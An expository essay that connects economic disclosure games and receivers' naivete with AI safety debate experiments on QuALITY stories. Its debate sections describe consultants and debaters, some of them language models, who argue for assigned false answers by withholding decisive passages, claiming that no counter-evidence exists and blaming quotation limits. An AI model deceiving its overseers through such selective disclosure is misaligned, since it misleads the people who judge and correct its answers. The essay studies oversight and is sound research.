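# Naive and Bounded Judges in Disclosure Games and in Language Model Debate Experiments

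## What the judge sees and what is kept back

People often have to make decisions using evidence that an interested party has selected. Economists study this situation with disclosure games, mathematical models in which an informed party chooses which true facts to reveal to someone who must then act. AI safety researchers study a similar situation, called debate, in which two AI systems, or two people standing in for them, argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In both settings, much depends on how the judge interprets the absence of evidence.

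*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case, a New York University experiment in which judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. In one story, "The Cool War", a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans in Stockholm. The judge had to decide whether he did this to (A) use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans or (B) have them cause trouble for the Americans. An adviser who had read the story was assigned to argue for B. The adviser relied on two accurate quotations, Pashkov's remark to the Cubans that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" and the haggling over ammunition that follows it. The adviser left out a later sentence, in which Pashkov drops an invoice he has lifted from the Cubans onto the front seat of a stolen car.

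The judge pressed for more, wrote at the end that "evidence could be being hidden here", and still favoured B at 60%, although the correct answer was A. In another session on the same question, a second adviser argued for A and produced the invoice, and the judge ended 99% sure of A. Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often such outcomes occur.

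In disclosure games, the adviser is called the sender and the judge is called the receiver. The sender is informed, has an interest in the outcome, and chooses what evidence to show; the receiver decides after seeing it. Debate papers call the sender an advocate, debater, or expert, and the receiver a judge. Disclosure is verifiable when a sender may withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. The sender holds a set of evidence E and may show any part of it but nothing outside it, and the receiver has to form a belief about the whole from that part. What a sender can do therefore depends on what is true, which theorists call partial verification. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) points out that the revelation principle can fail under this condition. That principle ordinarily lets a designer consider only schemes where everyone reports all they know.

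In its basic form, debate has two advocates who argue for opposing answers and a judge who picks one. The comparison protocol is consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an answer the experimenters assign at random, and so argues for the correct answer half the time. The session that went wrong over Pashkov was a consultancy.

### Naive judges and bounded judges

A naive receiver draws too weak an inference from the fact that a sender has withheld something. A skeptical receiver assumes that whatever the sender could have shown and did not is unfavorable to the sender. An invented example gives an idea of how much hangs on the difference. A consultant argues for B, and the judge begins at even odds. When B is true, four stories in five contain a passage that settles the matter; when B is false, none does. A consultant who has such a passage will show it. Suppose that none appears.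 The chance that B is true and the story happens to lack the passage is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the chance that B is false is 0.5, and so the correct belief in B is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. A wholly naive judge, who makes nothing of the silence, stays at 50%. A naivete parameter χ, between 0 and 1, describes the cases in between:

belief after silence = χ × prior belief + (1 − χ) × correct belief

With χ = 0.5 the judge in the example ends at 33%.

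A bounded judge, by contrast, is limited in access, knowledge, attention or skill. To arrive at 17%, the judge had to know that passages that settle the question appear in four out of five stories, and had to recognize one on sight. Someone who has not read the story may be able to do neither, however suspicious they are. A judge can also have either failing without the other. A diner who understands hygiene certificates but thinks nothing of a restaurant window without one is naive but not bounded. The judge in the Pashkov consultancy seems closer to being bounded but not naive, having voiced the right suspicion with no means of finding the invoice. Even this is uncertain, because 60% for B may have been too generous to a consultant the judge already distrusted. Either failing can produce the same wrong verdict, so accuracy alone does not distinguish the two in an experiment.

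*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses "naive judge" in a different sense from the disclosure literature, for a person or language model who sees only the question and the two possible answers, with no transcript. No advocate has addressed this judge, so there is no silence to misread. "No-help baseline" is a better name. The condition measures how well the judge does by guessing, and when the judge is a model, it also helps detect whether the model already knew the stories from its training data.

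### Why anyone proposed debate

Developers commonly train AI systems to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, the system learns to give answers that sound true. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game to provide a training signal for such questions. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

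Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Suppose the judge can carry out only quick checks, and the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which one. Alice then splits that half, Bob again names the false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality without having to count anything. If the enormous number has n bits, roughly n halvings are enough, although the range holds about 2ⁿ candidates. In general, a judge limited to polynomial-time checks can settle problems in the class NP when somebody presents a solution, whereas a debate played optimally before the same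 judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that complexity theorists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy. Human judges may believe what they want to hear, or fail to follow an argument even if they could check each step in isolation, and the theorem does not address either problem.

Later theoretical work has strengthened the guarantee. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the answering system to the correct answer on almost all questions, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol under which honesty is the best policy on each question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a formal model that even when the verdict is correct, the winning debater still has some choice over which correct claims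 to present, in what order and how to frame them. A small slant in each round can add up over many rounds to a good deal of information about something the judge was never asked to assess.

To test the idea in 2018, Irving and colleagues needed advocates more capable than the judge, but most existing systems were weaker than people. They proposed giving the advocates an advantage in information instead of ability, by letting them see what the judge cannot and limiting how much of it they can pass on. In their own trial, two agents saw a whole image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. Neither agent could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels to mislead. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly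 chosen pixels. When the agents chose the six pixels in debate, and the dishonest agent committed to one false digit from the start, the honest agent won on 88.9% of images.

The liars' successes clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues traced this to a rule that allowed agents to reveal only non-blank pixels. An honest agent could have refuted a false claim of 8 by showing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but was not allowed to. The judge's accuracy therefore depended partly on what kind of evidence the honest agent was allowed to show, apart from anyone's skill.

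### The hidden passage

For experiments in ordinary language, researchers needed texts too long to show a judge and questions that could not be answered by clever guessing. Many used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts. The texts are mostly science fiction stories and average 5,159 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired writers read each text in full before writing questions about it. Two groups then tried the questions. One group read the text at its own pace. The other saw the question and its four options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had five more seconds to answer.

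A question belongs to the hard subset if most of the hurried group got it wrong while the leisurely readers got it right. There are 3,360 of these, about half of the total. Their answers are hard to find in a hurry, but fresh readers with unlimited time answered 89.1% of a sample correctly. Most of the hard questions require only part of the text. Readers rated 81.3% of them as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only 26.1% as needing a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused 202 of the questions, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most of them. This is a weakness in a test of long-range reading but convenient for a study of disclosure, because the outcome can depend on whether an advocate shows the judge a few particular paragraphs.

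In a hidden-passage experiment, the advocates can read the text but the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues took hard questions about science fiction stories and dropped those that could be answered from a sentence or two. They kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had most often named as the best distractor. General knowledge is of little use because the stories are invented, and in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each option a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. The judge may be as intelligent as the advocates but knows less about the story.

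The design gives the judge less access to the stories than the debaters have. It doesn't test what happens when the judge is instead weaker at reasoning, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. When the judge is a language model, even the difference in access is doubtful, because the stories are in the public domain and may have been in the model's training data.

### Where disclosure games and debates part company

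A consultancy is close to a disclosure game with one sender. The advocate knows the text, is told to win the verdict whatever the truth is, and cannot forge a quotation. Michael and colleagues highlighted verbatim excerpts in yellow. Khan and colleagues used software to tag each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

But an advocate may write anything around the quotations. Pashkov's consultant presented the arms sale as clear proof of a Soviet and Cuban alliance against the United States, which was the consultant's own interpretation. Economists call statements that carry no penalty and cannot be checked cheap talk, and a standard game of verifiable disclosure has none. This freedom matters most when an advocate claims that something is absent. In feedback sessions at New York University, participants noted that a dishonest consultant, asked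 for evidence on the other side, can reply that the text contains none. A sender in the standard game cannot make that claim, because it can only show evidence or stay silent.

The debates also limit how much an advocate can reveal, whereas the simplest disclosure models let a sender reveal everything without penalty. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, each advocate could quote 250 characters a turn from stories averaging 27,700, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of the text. Khan and colleagues limited the whole transcript to 900 words. Even an honest advocate must therefore leave out nearly everything, and a dishonest one can blame the limit for its omissions. When the judge asked what an advocate for A would cite, Pashkov's consultant quoted part of a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested, then said the quotation space had run out. It never quoted the lines just after that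 passage, where the Cubans complain of having "been framed by a fat little Russian".

Senders in disclosure games often differ by degree. A product may be excellent, fair or poor, and the seller of a fair one gains by distinguishing it from a poor one. These differences drive unraveling, the chain of reasoning by which every type of sender except the worst ends up disclosing. The choice in these experiments is cruder, because there are only two answers and the advocates do not choose which one to defend. Irving and colleagues had intended agents to pick their own answers, both the same one if they liked, so that nobody would have to lie. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers so that each side had an advocate, and made consultants wrong half the time as a deliberately harsh stand-in for a system trained on human ratings. A consultant with a false answer has to keep arguing for it, whereas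 a seller with a poor product can keep quiet and accept a low price.

In some of the experiments, judges can also question the advocates, which makes an advocate's silence more informative. An advocate may leave out a passage nobody requested because there was no room for it, but dodging a direct request suggests that the answer would hurt the advocate's case. Irving and colleagues described an extreme version, in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each of the two may reveal one pixel. If Alice misstates the color of a pixel, Bob wins by revealing it, so if he reveals nothing, he has in effect admitted that her claim is true. This inference requires an opponent who would notice an error and know how to expose it. Michael and colleagues had advocates who sometimes misread the story, and they told judges only to work out which answer the question's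 author had marked as correct. They allowed that, at worst, a judge might have to require positive proof, which would give up some of the power of the original proposal, where a failure to refute a claim counts as evidence for it.

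## How skepticism makes an interested party disclose everything

A sender knows a number, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. She can prove the number to a receiver at no cost, or she can say nothing, but she cannot fake a proof. The receiver then guesses the average of the numbers he still considers possible, because he wants to minimize his expected squared error. The sender wants the guess to be high, whatever the number is.

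Suppose he begins by treating silence as uninformative. The average of all five numbers is 3, so he guesses 3 whenever she says nothing, and a sender with a 4 or a 5 does better by proving it. Silence can then come only from a 1, a 2 or a 3. Their average is 2, so he lowers his guess to 2, and a sender with a 3 now prefers to prove it. That leaves 1 and 2, so he lowers his guess to 1.5, and a sender with a 2 proves it as well. Silence can now come only from a 1, so he guesses 1. A sender with a 1 gets the same guess whether or not she proves it, so the process stops.

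These rounds are steps in an argument and needn't happen one after another in time. They continue as long as the silent group contains different numbers, because its best member is above the group's average and would gain by disclosing. If the receiver is fully naive and keeps guessing 3, the argument stops after the first step. Senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and he overestimates both.

The number of steps the receiver has to think through depends on how finely the senders differ. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, use the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9. Those above 2.9 then reveal theirs, and the silent average drops to 2.45. Each further round halves the gap between the silent average and 2.0 but never closes it.

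### Apples and salesmen

Economists usually credit the result to two papers from 1981, although Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart had published a version about takeover bids the year before. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the label gives no number, they conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label promises at least six, they conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The argument therefore covers vague statements as well as silence. Buyers deal with the seller only once, but they don't need a record of his past behavior because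 they understand what he stands to gain.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns more when the buyer buys more. His report must be true, but it can be as precise or as vague as he likes. Milgrom proved full disclosure without reasoning in rounds. In equilibrium, every salesman does at least as well as he would by disclosing all his data, because he always has that option. So the buyer never underestimates a product. A buyer with correct beliefs is also right on average, so if he never guesses too low, he can never guess too high either. In the game with five numbers, a guess of 3 after universal silence is too high for the 1 and the 2 but too low for the 4 and the 5, so the senders who hold the 4 and the 5 would reveal their numbers.

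The proof requires the buyer to take reports seriously. In a Nash equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. The game has another such equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores the salesman and the salesman therefore tells him nothing useful. Milgrom ruled this out by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after every possible report, including those he did not expect. Such a buyer would not ignore precise evidence of high quality.

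### Assuming the worst

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary when the decisionmaker is strategically sophisticated, understands the relevant variables and knows what the interested party wants. (They also asked when competition can make up for a decisionmaker who falls short of this.)

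With one sender, the sophisticated receiver can consider every state of the world in which she could truthfully have made her report, and assume the one she would least like him to believe. In the game with five numbers, he answers "at least 3" with a guess of 3, "either 2 or 5" with a guess of 2, and silence with a guess of 1. A sender with a 5 therefore has to rule out every lower number to get a guess of 5. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the general requirement that every message must have a worst-case type, meaning a type such that any sender able to send the message would rather have the receiver know her true type than mistake her for that one.

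A receiver who follows this rule doesn't need to know how likely each number is, whereas the averages of 3, 2 and 1.5 in the round-by-round argument depended on the numbers being equally likely. If 99 senders in 100 held a 5, he would still guess 1 when a sender stayed silent, and he would still be right, because all 99 would have shown him their 5. The rule is accurate only because senders anticipate it and respond to it.

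### What the receiver has to know

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) lists the standard assumptions behind full disclosure: everyone knows that the sender has the information, disclosing it costs nothing, and the receiver can verify it. The receiver must also understand what the sender wants. Small changes to the game with five numbers show how much full disclosure depends on each of these conditions.

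Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether the sender wants a high guess or a low one, and the receiver guesses 3 when the sender is silent. A sender who wants a high guess conceals a 1 or a 2, and one who wants a low guess conceals a 4 or a 5. The average of 1, 2, 4 and 5 is 3, so the receiver's guess is correct and neither player has a reason to change strategy. Most of the information stays hidden even though the receiver is rational. Knowing the sender's preferences doesn't always help, either. *From Design to Disclosure* discusses a buyer who could prove to a seller how much she values his product but gains nothing by doing so, because he would then charge her exactly that much. In a consultancy, the judge does know the sender's preferences, because the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending.

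The receiver also has to know what the sender could have shown. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom pointed out that his model goes further and in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A judge in a hidden-passage experiment can check that a quotation is genuine but cannot check that statement.

Sometimes a sender has favorable information but cannot prove it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) explains that unraveling breaks down under partial verifiability, when some types of sender have no message that sets them apart from all the others. If only a 5 can be proved, silence is worth 2.5, the average of 1 to 4, and a sender with a 4 has no way to get more. An advocate is in the same position when the correct answer depends on the overall sense of a story and no short passage establishes it. The paper also identifies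 conditions under which full revelation returns when the sender secretly chooses what to learn, but an advocate who has been given the story already has the information.

Disclosure can also have a cost, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) emphasizes that a small one makes little difference. Unraveling fails only if some senders would be worse off proving their information, after the cost, than being taken for the worst type. Suppose a proof costs the sender 0.4 points. A sender with a 2 nets 1.6 by proving it, which still beats the 1.5 she would get by hiding among the 1s and 2s, so unraveling proceeds as before. At a cost of 0.75, there are two stable outcomes. If the receiver expects only 1s to be silent, he guesses 1, and the sender with a 2 proves it and nets 1.25. If he expects both 1s and 2s to be silent, he guesses 1.5, and she stays silent. Once the cost exceeds 1, a sender with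 a 2 would rather be taken for a 1 than prove her number, so full disclosure is impossible.

Grossman showed that a warranty may reveal quality when proving it directly costs too much. A car dealer may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but anyone can see later whether it broke down. A buyer with a full warranty need not care about quality, so he takes an offer of anything less as a sign that the dealer expects the car to break down.

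Unraveling also depends on the kind of decision the receiver makes. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies a receiver with only a finite number of actions, so a slightly better opinion of the sender may not get her a better outcome. Suppose a buyer takes an item only if he expects a quality of at least 2.5. If every sender is silent, he expects 3 and buys. Senders with a 4 or a 5 then gain nothing from proving it, so unraveling never starts. In another equilibrium, the buyer refuses anything unproven, because senders with a 3, 4 or 5 all provide proof. Even then, he need not learn which of the three he has bought. A judge who can only answer A or B resembles this buyer. When the judge gives a percentage, as in the Pashkov consultancy, the advocate can gain from each further piece of evidence.

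### When there is no room for everything

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. He found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no more favorable than the worst one reported. With this limit, the model comes closer to a debate in which each advocate may quote 250 characters a turn.

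Suppose a product's quality is the average of three test scores, each drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the salesman has time to show only one. He shows a 0.8. The buyer infers that the other two scores lie between 0 and 0.8, so he expects each to be 0.4 and estimates the quality at (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.53. A naive buyer expects each missing score to be 0.5, so his estimate of 0.6 is too high. A buyer who assumed both missing scores were zero would estimate about 0.27, which is far too low.

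The correct discount is mild here because even the seller of an excellent product has to leave out two scores. The buyer therefore learns only from which score the seller chose to show, not from the absence of the others. Milgrom's result requires the facts to be independent and of one kind, but passages in a story are neither independent nor all of one kind. One sentence about an invoice can outweigh everything else an advocate quotes. Still, when an advocate who could quote any part of the text offers a weak quotation, the judge has good reason to doubt that a much stronger one exists.

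### When the sender may have nothing to show

As a next step, Milgrom suggested making the amount of data the salesman holds random and impossible to verify. Ronald Dye studied this case in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed it in 1988. In their model, a manager may or may not have evidence about a firm's value, and a manager without evidence cannot prove they have none. As Smith explains, this lets managers with bad news pass as managers with no news.

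Suppose the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the sender has evidence of it with probability one half. Senders with evidence disclose values above some threshold T and withhold values below it. Silence then comes from two groups:

- senders without evidence, who make up 1/2 of all senders and whose values average 1/2;
- senders who are withholding, who make up T/2 of all senders and whose values average T/2.

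The correct estimate after silence is the average over both groups, weighted by their size:

(1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) / (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T)

A sender at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing T and taking this estimate, so the two are equal. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T and the correct estimate after silence are both √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A fully naive receiver would estimate 0.5, and under full unraveling the estimate would be 0.

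The round-by-round argument still applies here, but the estimate soon stops falling. If nobody discloses, the judge estimates a silent sender's value at 0.5. Once senders with evidence and values above 0.5 disclose, the estimate falls to 0.417, and after one more round to 0.414, where it stays. Senders without evidence must stay silent however low the estimate falls, which keeps the silent group's average up. In equilibrium, about 71% of all senders are silent, and about 71% of those have no evidence.

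Senders adjust to the receiver they expect, so the receiver's errors depend on how senders respond to him as well as on his own guess. The table below shows this for three receivers in the same example.

| Receiver | Guess after silence | Values that informed senders withhold | True average after silence | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully naive | 0.50 | below 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.063 |
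| Correct | 0.41 | below 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.057 |
| Assumes the worst | 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.167 |

The receiver who assumes the worst sees all the evidence that exists but still does much worse than the naive one. Only senders with no evidence stay silent, and he guesses 0 for all of them although their average is 0.5. The same rule worked perfectly in the game with five numbers. Smith notes that, under any disclosure policy, the true average after silence is at least the equilibrium estimate. That estimate is 0.41 in this example, so any lower guess, including 0, is too low however the senders behave.

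For a value spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold is √p / (1 + √p), where p is the chance that the sender has no evidence. It rises with p and always stays below the average of 0.5, as Smith proves for the model in general. The rise is steep when p is near zero. Silence is worth 0.09 if one sender in a hundred has no evidence, and 0.24 if one in ten has none. Full unraveling requires the receiver to be certain that the sender has evidence, and even a little doubt substantially raises the value the receiver should assign to silence.

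The consultancy example in which the judge should end at 17% has the same structure. When the consultant was defending the right answer, the story lacked a decisive passage one time in five, so the correct belief after seeing no quotation was low but not zero. A judge who treated every missing quotation as proof that the consultant was wrong would reject some consultants who were right. The skeptical rule required no probabilities, but to do better here the judge needs the one-in-five figure, just as a receiver in Dye's model has to know how often senders have nothing to disclose.

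This kind of uncertainty can persist even after the sender has disclosed a lot. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes a hedge fund that trades its own money before it accepts outside investors. The investors do not know when trading started, so the manager can show only recent returns, and they cannot tell whether the record is complete, however long it is. Jiang finds that managers sometimes leave in early losses they could have cut. If everyone with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly poor results would do better to reveal them.

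### What silence proves in a market

Incomplete disclosure in a market is therefore weak evidence that buyers are naive. Disclosure may be costly for sellers, or buyers may be correctly allowing for sellers who have nothing to show. Smith suggests which explanation fits which setting. Companies that redact contracts they must file with regulators clearly have the information, so cost is the likelier reason, usually the cost of informing competitors. A drug company with a patent has less to fear from competitors, but outsiders don't know when a trial will produce a result, so Dye's model may suit it better. That model fits companies' forecasts of their own earnings less well, because it is hard to see how managers could know nothing useful about them.

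Real companies also disclose more than these models predict. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models could not account for how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candor, or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet. The basic models leave out both motives because the managers in them care only about today's share price. Companies may therefore disclose a great deal for reasons unrelated to investors' skepticism.

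Even the price that buyers pay after silence may not show whether they are naive. In the worked example, half the sellers have evidence, buyers reason correctly, and an item whose seller says nothing sells for 0.41. In a second market, every seller has evidence and buyers are partly naive, with a naivete parameter χ of 0.71. Sellers again withhold values below 0.41. The silent items are worth 0.21 on average, but buyers mix this with the prior average of 0.5 and pay 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.21, which is again 0.41.

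The two markets differ in the value of the silent items. In the first, these items really are worth 0.41 on average, while in the second, buyers pay about twice what the items are worth. Silence is also more common in the first market, where 71% of sellers are silent, compared with 41% in the second. To measure naivete, a researcher therefore has to find out what the silent items were worth or how many silent sellers had evidence. A laboratory experimenter can fix how many senders have evidence in advance, by giving every sender proof and making sure every receiver knows it.

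## How much real receivers infer from silence

A receiver who stops partway through the unraveling argument will guess too high after silence. To estimate the degree of naivete from the size of that error, economists need a model of incomplete reasoning, and most use cursed equilibrium or level-k.

### Modeling a naive receiver

Eyster and Rabin (2005) named the model in *Cursed Equilibrium* after the winner's curse, the tendency of winning bidders to pay more than an item is worth. In one early experiment, students bid for jars of coins that each held $8. Their estimates of the contents averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, presumably because the students who overestimated the most bid the highest. A careful bidder would have considered what it would mean if everyone else had bid less, and lowered their own bid accordingly.

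A cursed player correctly predicts how often other people take each action but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. Eyster and Rabin's example is a used car priced at $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and will sell only a lemon at that price. A buyer with naivete χ puts weight χ on the belief that sellers accept the price equally often whichever car they own. He therefore thinks a car the seller agrees to sell is good with probability χ/2, and values it at $1,500χ. If χ is above 2/3, he agrees to buy, and any car he gets is a lemon.

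In general, a cursed player who sees an action a believes that the other person is of type t with probability

[(1 − χ) × P(a given t) / P(a) + χ] × P(t)

This is the same weighted average of prior and correct belief that defines the naivete parameter. In Eyster and Rabin's account, such a player fails to think properly about how other people use what they know, but he doesn't have to believe they are foolish.

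Applied to the game with five numbers, the formula becomes

guess after silence = χ × 3 + (1 − χ) × true average of the silent numbers

Suppose χ is 0.5 and senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. The silent numbers average 1.5, so the receiver guesses 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A sender with a 2 does better staying silent, because proving her number would get her a guess of only 2. A sender with a 3 does better proving hers. No sender gains by switching, so unraveling stops with 1 and 2 still hidden.

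A less naive receiver may still see full disclosure. If senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, he guesses 1.5 + 1.5χ, so those with a 2 gain from hiding it only if χ is above 1/3. Below 1/3, every sender except the one with a 1 proves her number, as the standard theory predicts, but the receiver still guesses too high when a sender stays silent. With χ = 0.25, he guesses 1.5 when the number is certainly 1. Between 1/3 and 1/2, both outcomes are stable, so the same receiver might face senders who hide 2s or senders who reveal them. Disclosure rates alone are therefore a poor measure of naivete, even when every sender has proof.

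Level-k models instead classify people by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 sender discloses or stays silent at random, so a level-1 receiver, who expects such senders, learns nothing from silence and guesses 3. A sender who expects a guess of 3 hides a 1 or a 2, and a receiver who anticipates this guesses 1.5. The guess therefore drops from 3 to 1.5 in a single step. An average guess of 2.25 could come from a group in which everyone is half naive, or from one in which half the people guess 3 and the other half guess 1.5. Only data on individuals can distinguish the two.

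The winner's curse may not carry over to silence, because a bidder has to imagine winning before it happens, whereas a receiver sees that the sender has said nothing. Cohen and Li (2022) propose a version of cursed equilibrium in which people neglect information from hypothetical events but draw inferences from events they observe. If a blank message counts as an observed event, receivers should do better with silence than bidders do in auctions.

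### An experiment with five secret numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran the game with five numbers on 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, in 23 sessions at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired people anonymously and drew a secret number for each pair, with every number from 1 to 5 equally likely. The sender saw the number and clicked either "report" or "skip". If the sender reported, the receiver saw the true number. If the sender skipped, the receiver saw a blank message space. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half.

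The instructions explained that senders had only these two options. A receiver who saw a blank space therefore knew that the sender had proof and had chosen not to use it. This removes the uncertainty in Dye's model about whether the sender has evidence. Jin and colleagues called the roles "S Player" and "R Player" and did not mention products or sellers, to avoid suggesting how people ought to behave.

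The payoffs, in experimental currency, were:

- for the receiver, 110 − 20 × |secret number − guess|^1.4
- for the sender, 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4

Subjects saw the payoffs in a table, so they did not need the formulas. A sender earned 110 units if the receiver guessed 5 and about 57 if he guessed 3, but lost about 29 if he guessed 1. Subjects earned $26.60 on average, including a $5 show-up fee.

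Jin and colleagues varied roles and feedback across three groups. The first group, of 114 people, kept the same roles throughout and received no feedback between rounds. The second, of 120, also received no feedback, but the computer assigned their roles anew each round. The third, of 90, had their roles assigned in the same way as the second and, after every round, saw the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own payoff. No group combined fixed roles with feedback, so the effect of feedback is best tested by comparing the second and third groups.

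Across all sessions, senders disclosed a 1 in 11.0% of cases and a 2 in 44.5%. They disclosed a 3 more than 80% of the time, and a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, switching roles | Feedback, switching roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders disclosing a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders disclosing a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders disclosing a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
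| Senders disclosing a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders disclosing a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average error | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| χ implied by the averages | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

These figures come from the 2018 revision of the working paper. Jin, Luca and Martin published the study in 2021 with the same main conclusions. The published article's online appendix repeats the figures for people who switched roles without feedback, including the 42.6%, 1.80 and 2.28.

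The last row of the table applies the formula for the five numbers to the averages. This estimate is rough because it attributes the whole error to naivete. Receivers without feedback made a little more than half the correction for silence that they should have. Eyster and Rabin estimated a χ of 0.63 for experienced bidders in one two-person auction, and values mostly between 0.4 and 0.9 in a series of auctions with four or more bidders. The receivers' 0.40 is at the low end of that range, as one might expect if silence is easier to interpret than a hypothetical win.

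Experience as a sender did not help receivers interpret silence. People who switched roles had hidden low numbers themselves, yet they guessed no lower after silence than people who had only been receivers.

Senders with a 1 gained most from the receivers' optimism. In the fixed-role sessions, receivers guessed 1.25 on average when a sender disclosed a 1 and 2.24 when a sender stayed silent. Hiding a 2 gained almost nothing, because receivers guessed 2.20 on average when they saw the 2. After silence, receivers earned 10% to 13% less than they would have with the best guess given how senders actually behaved, and 21% to 26% less than they would have under full disclosure. The second loss is larger because it includes what even a perfectly skeptical receiver would have lost from missing information.

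### What receivers believed

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked receivers how often senders had disclosed each number, and asked senders what receivers had guessed on average when a sender disclosed nothing. They did not pay anyone for accurate answers.

Senders understood receivers well. In the fixed-role sessions, they estimated the average guess at 2.27, close to the actual 2.24. More than 85% of their decisions were consistent with disclosing only numbers above the guess they expected. Receivers understood senders less well, even though everyone came from the same pool. Those in fixed roles thought senders had disclosed 27% of their 2s, but senders had actually disclosed 42%. They also underestimated how often senders disclosed 3s. A receiver with these beliefs expects too many 2s and 3s among the silent senders and will guess too high.

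Receivers' guesses closely followed their beliefs about how often senders disclosed. Jin and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the average hidden number implied by each receiver's stated disclosure rates. When this average was one unit higher, the receiver's guesses were about 0.7 units higher. This is good evidence that the errors were at least partly errors of inference and not just careless clicking.

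The beliefs do not quite match cursed equilibrium, however. Senders in the fixed-role sessions disclosed 66% of all numbers. A cursed receiver with a χ of 0.4 blends that overall rate with the true rate for 2s, and so should believe that senders disclosed about 51% of their 2s, which is too high. The receivers' answer of 27% was too low. They seem to have understood that senders hide low numbers but to have overestimated how often senders hid middle ones. A level-k receiver who expects senders to hide anything short of clearly good news would make this mistake. The answers were unpaid recollections, so they can't establish which model is right, but they suggest that the naivete parameter measures the size of people's errors better than it describes their reasoning.

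### Confusion, generosity and caution

Receivers may guess too high after silence for reasons other than naivete. A receiver who doesn't understand the game and clicks at random will guess 3 on average, the same as a fully naive receiver. A generous receiver might guess high on purpose to give the sender more money. A correct guess of 1 earns the receiver 110 units but makes the sender lose 29, which some people may find uncomfortable.

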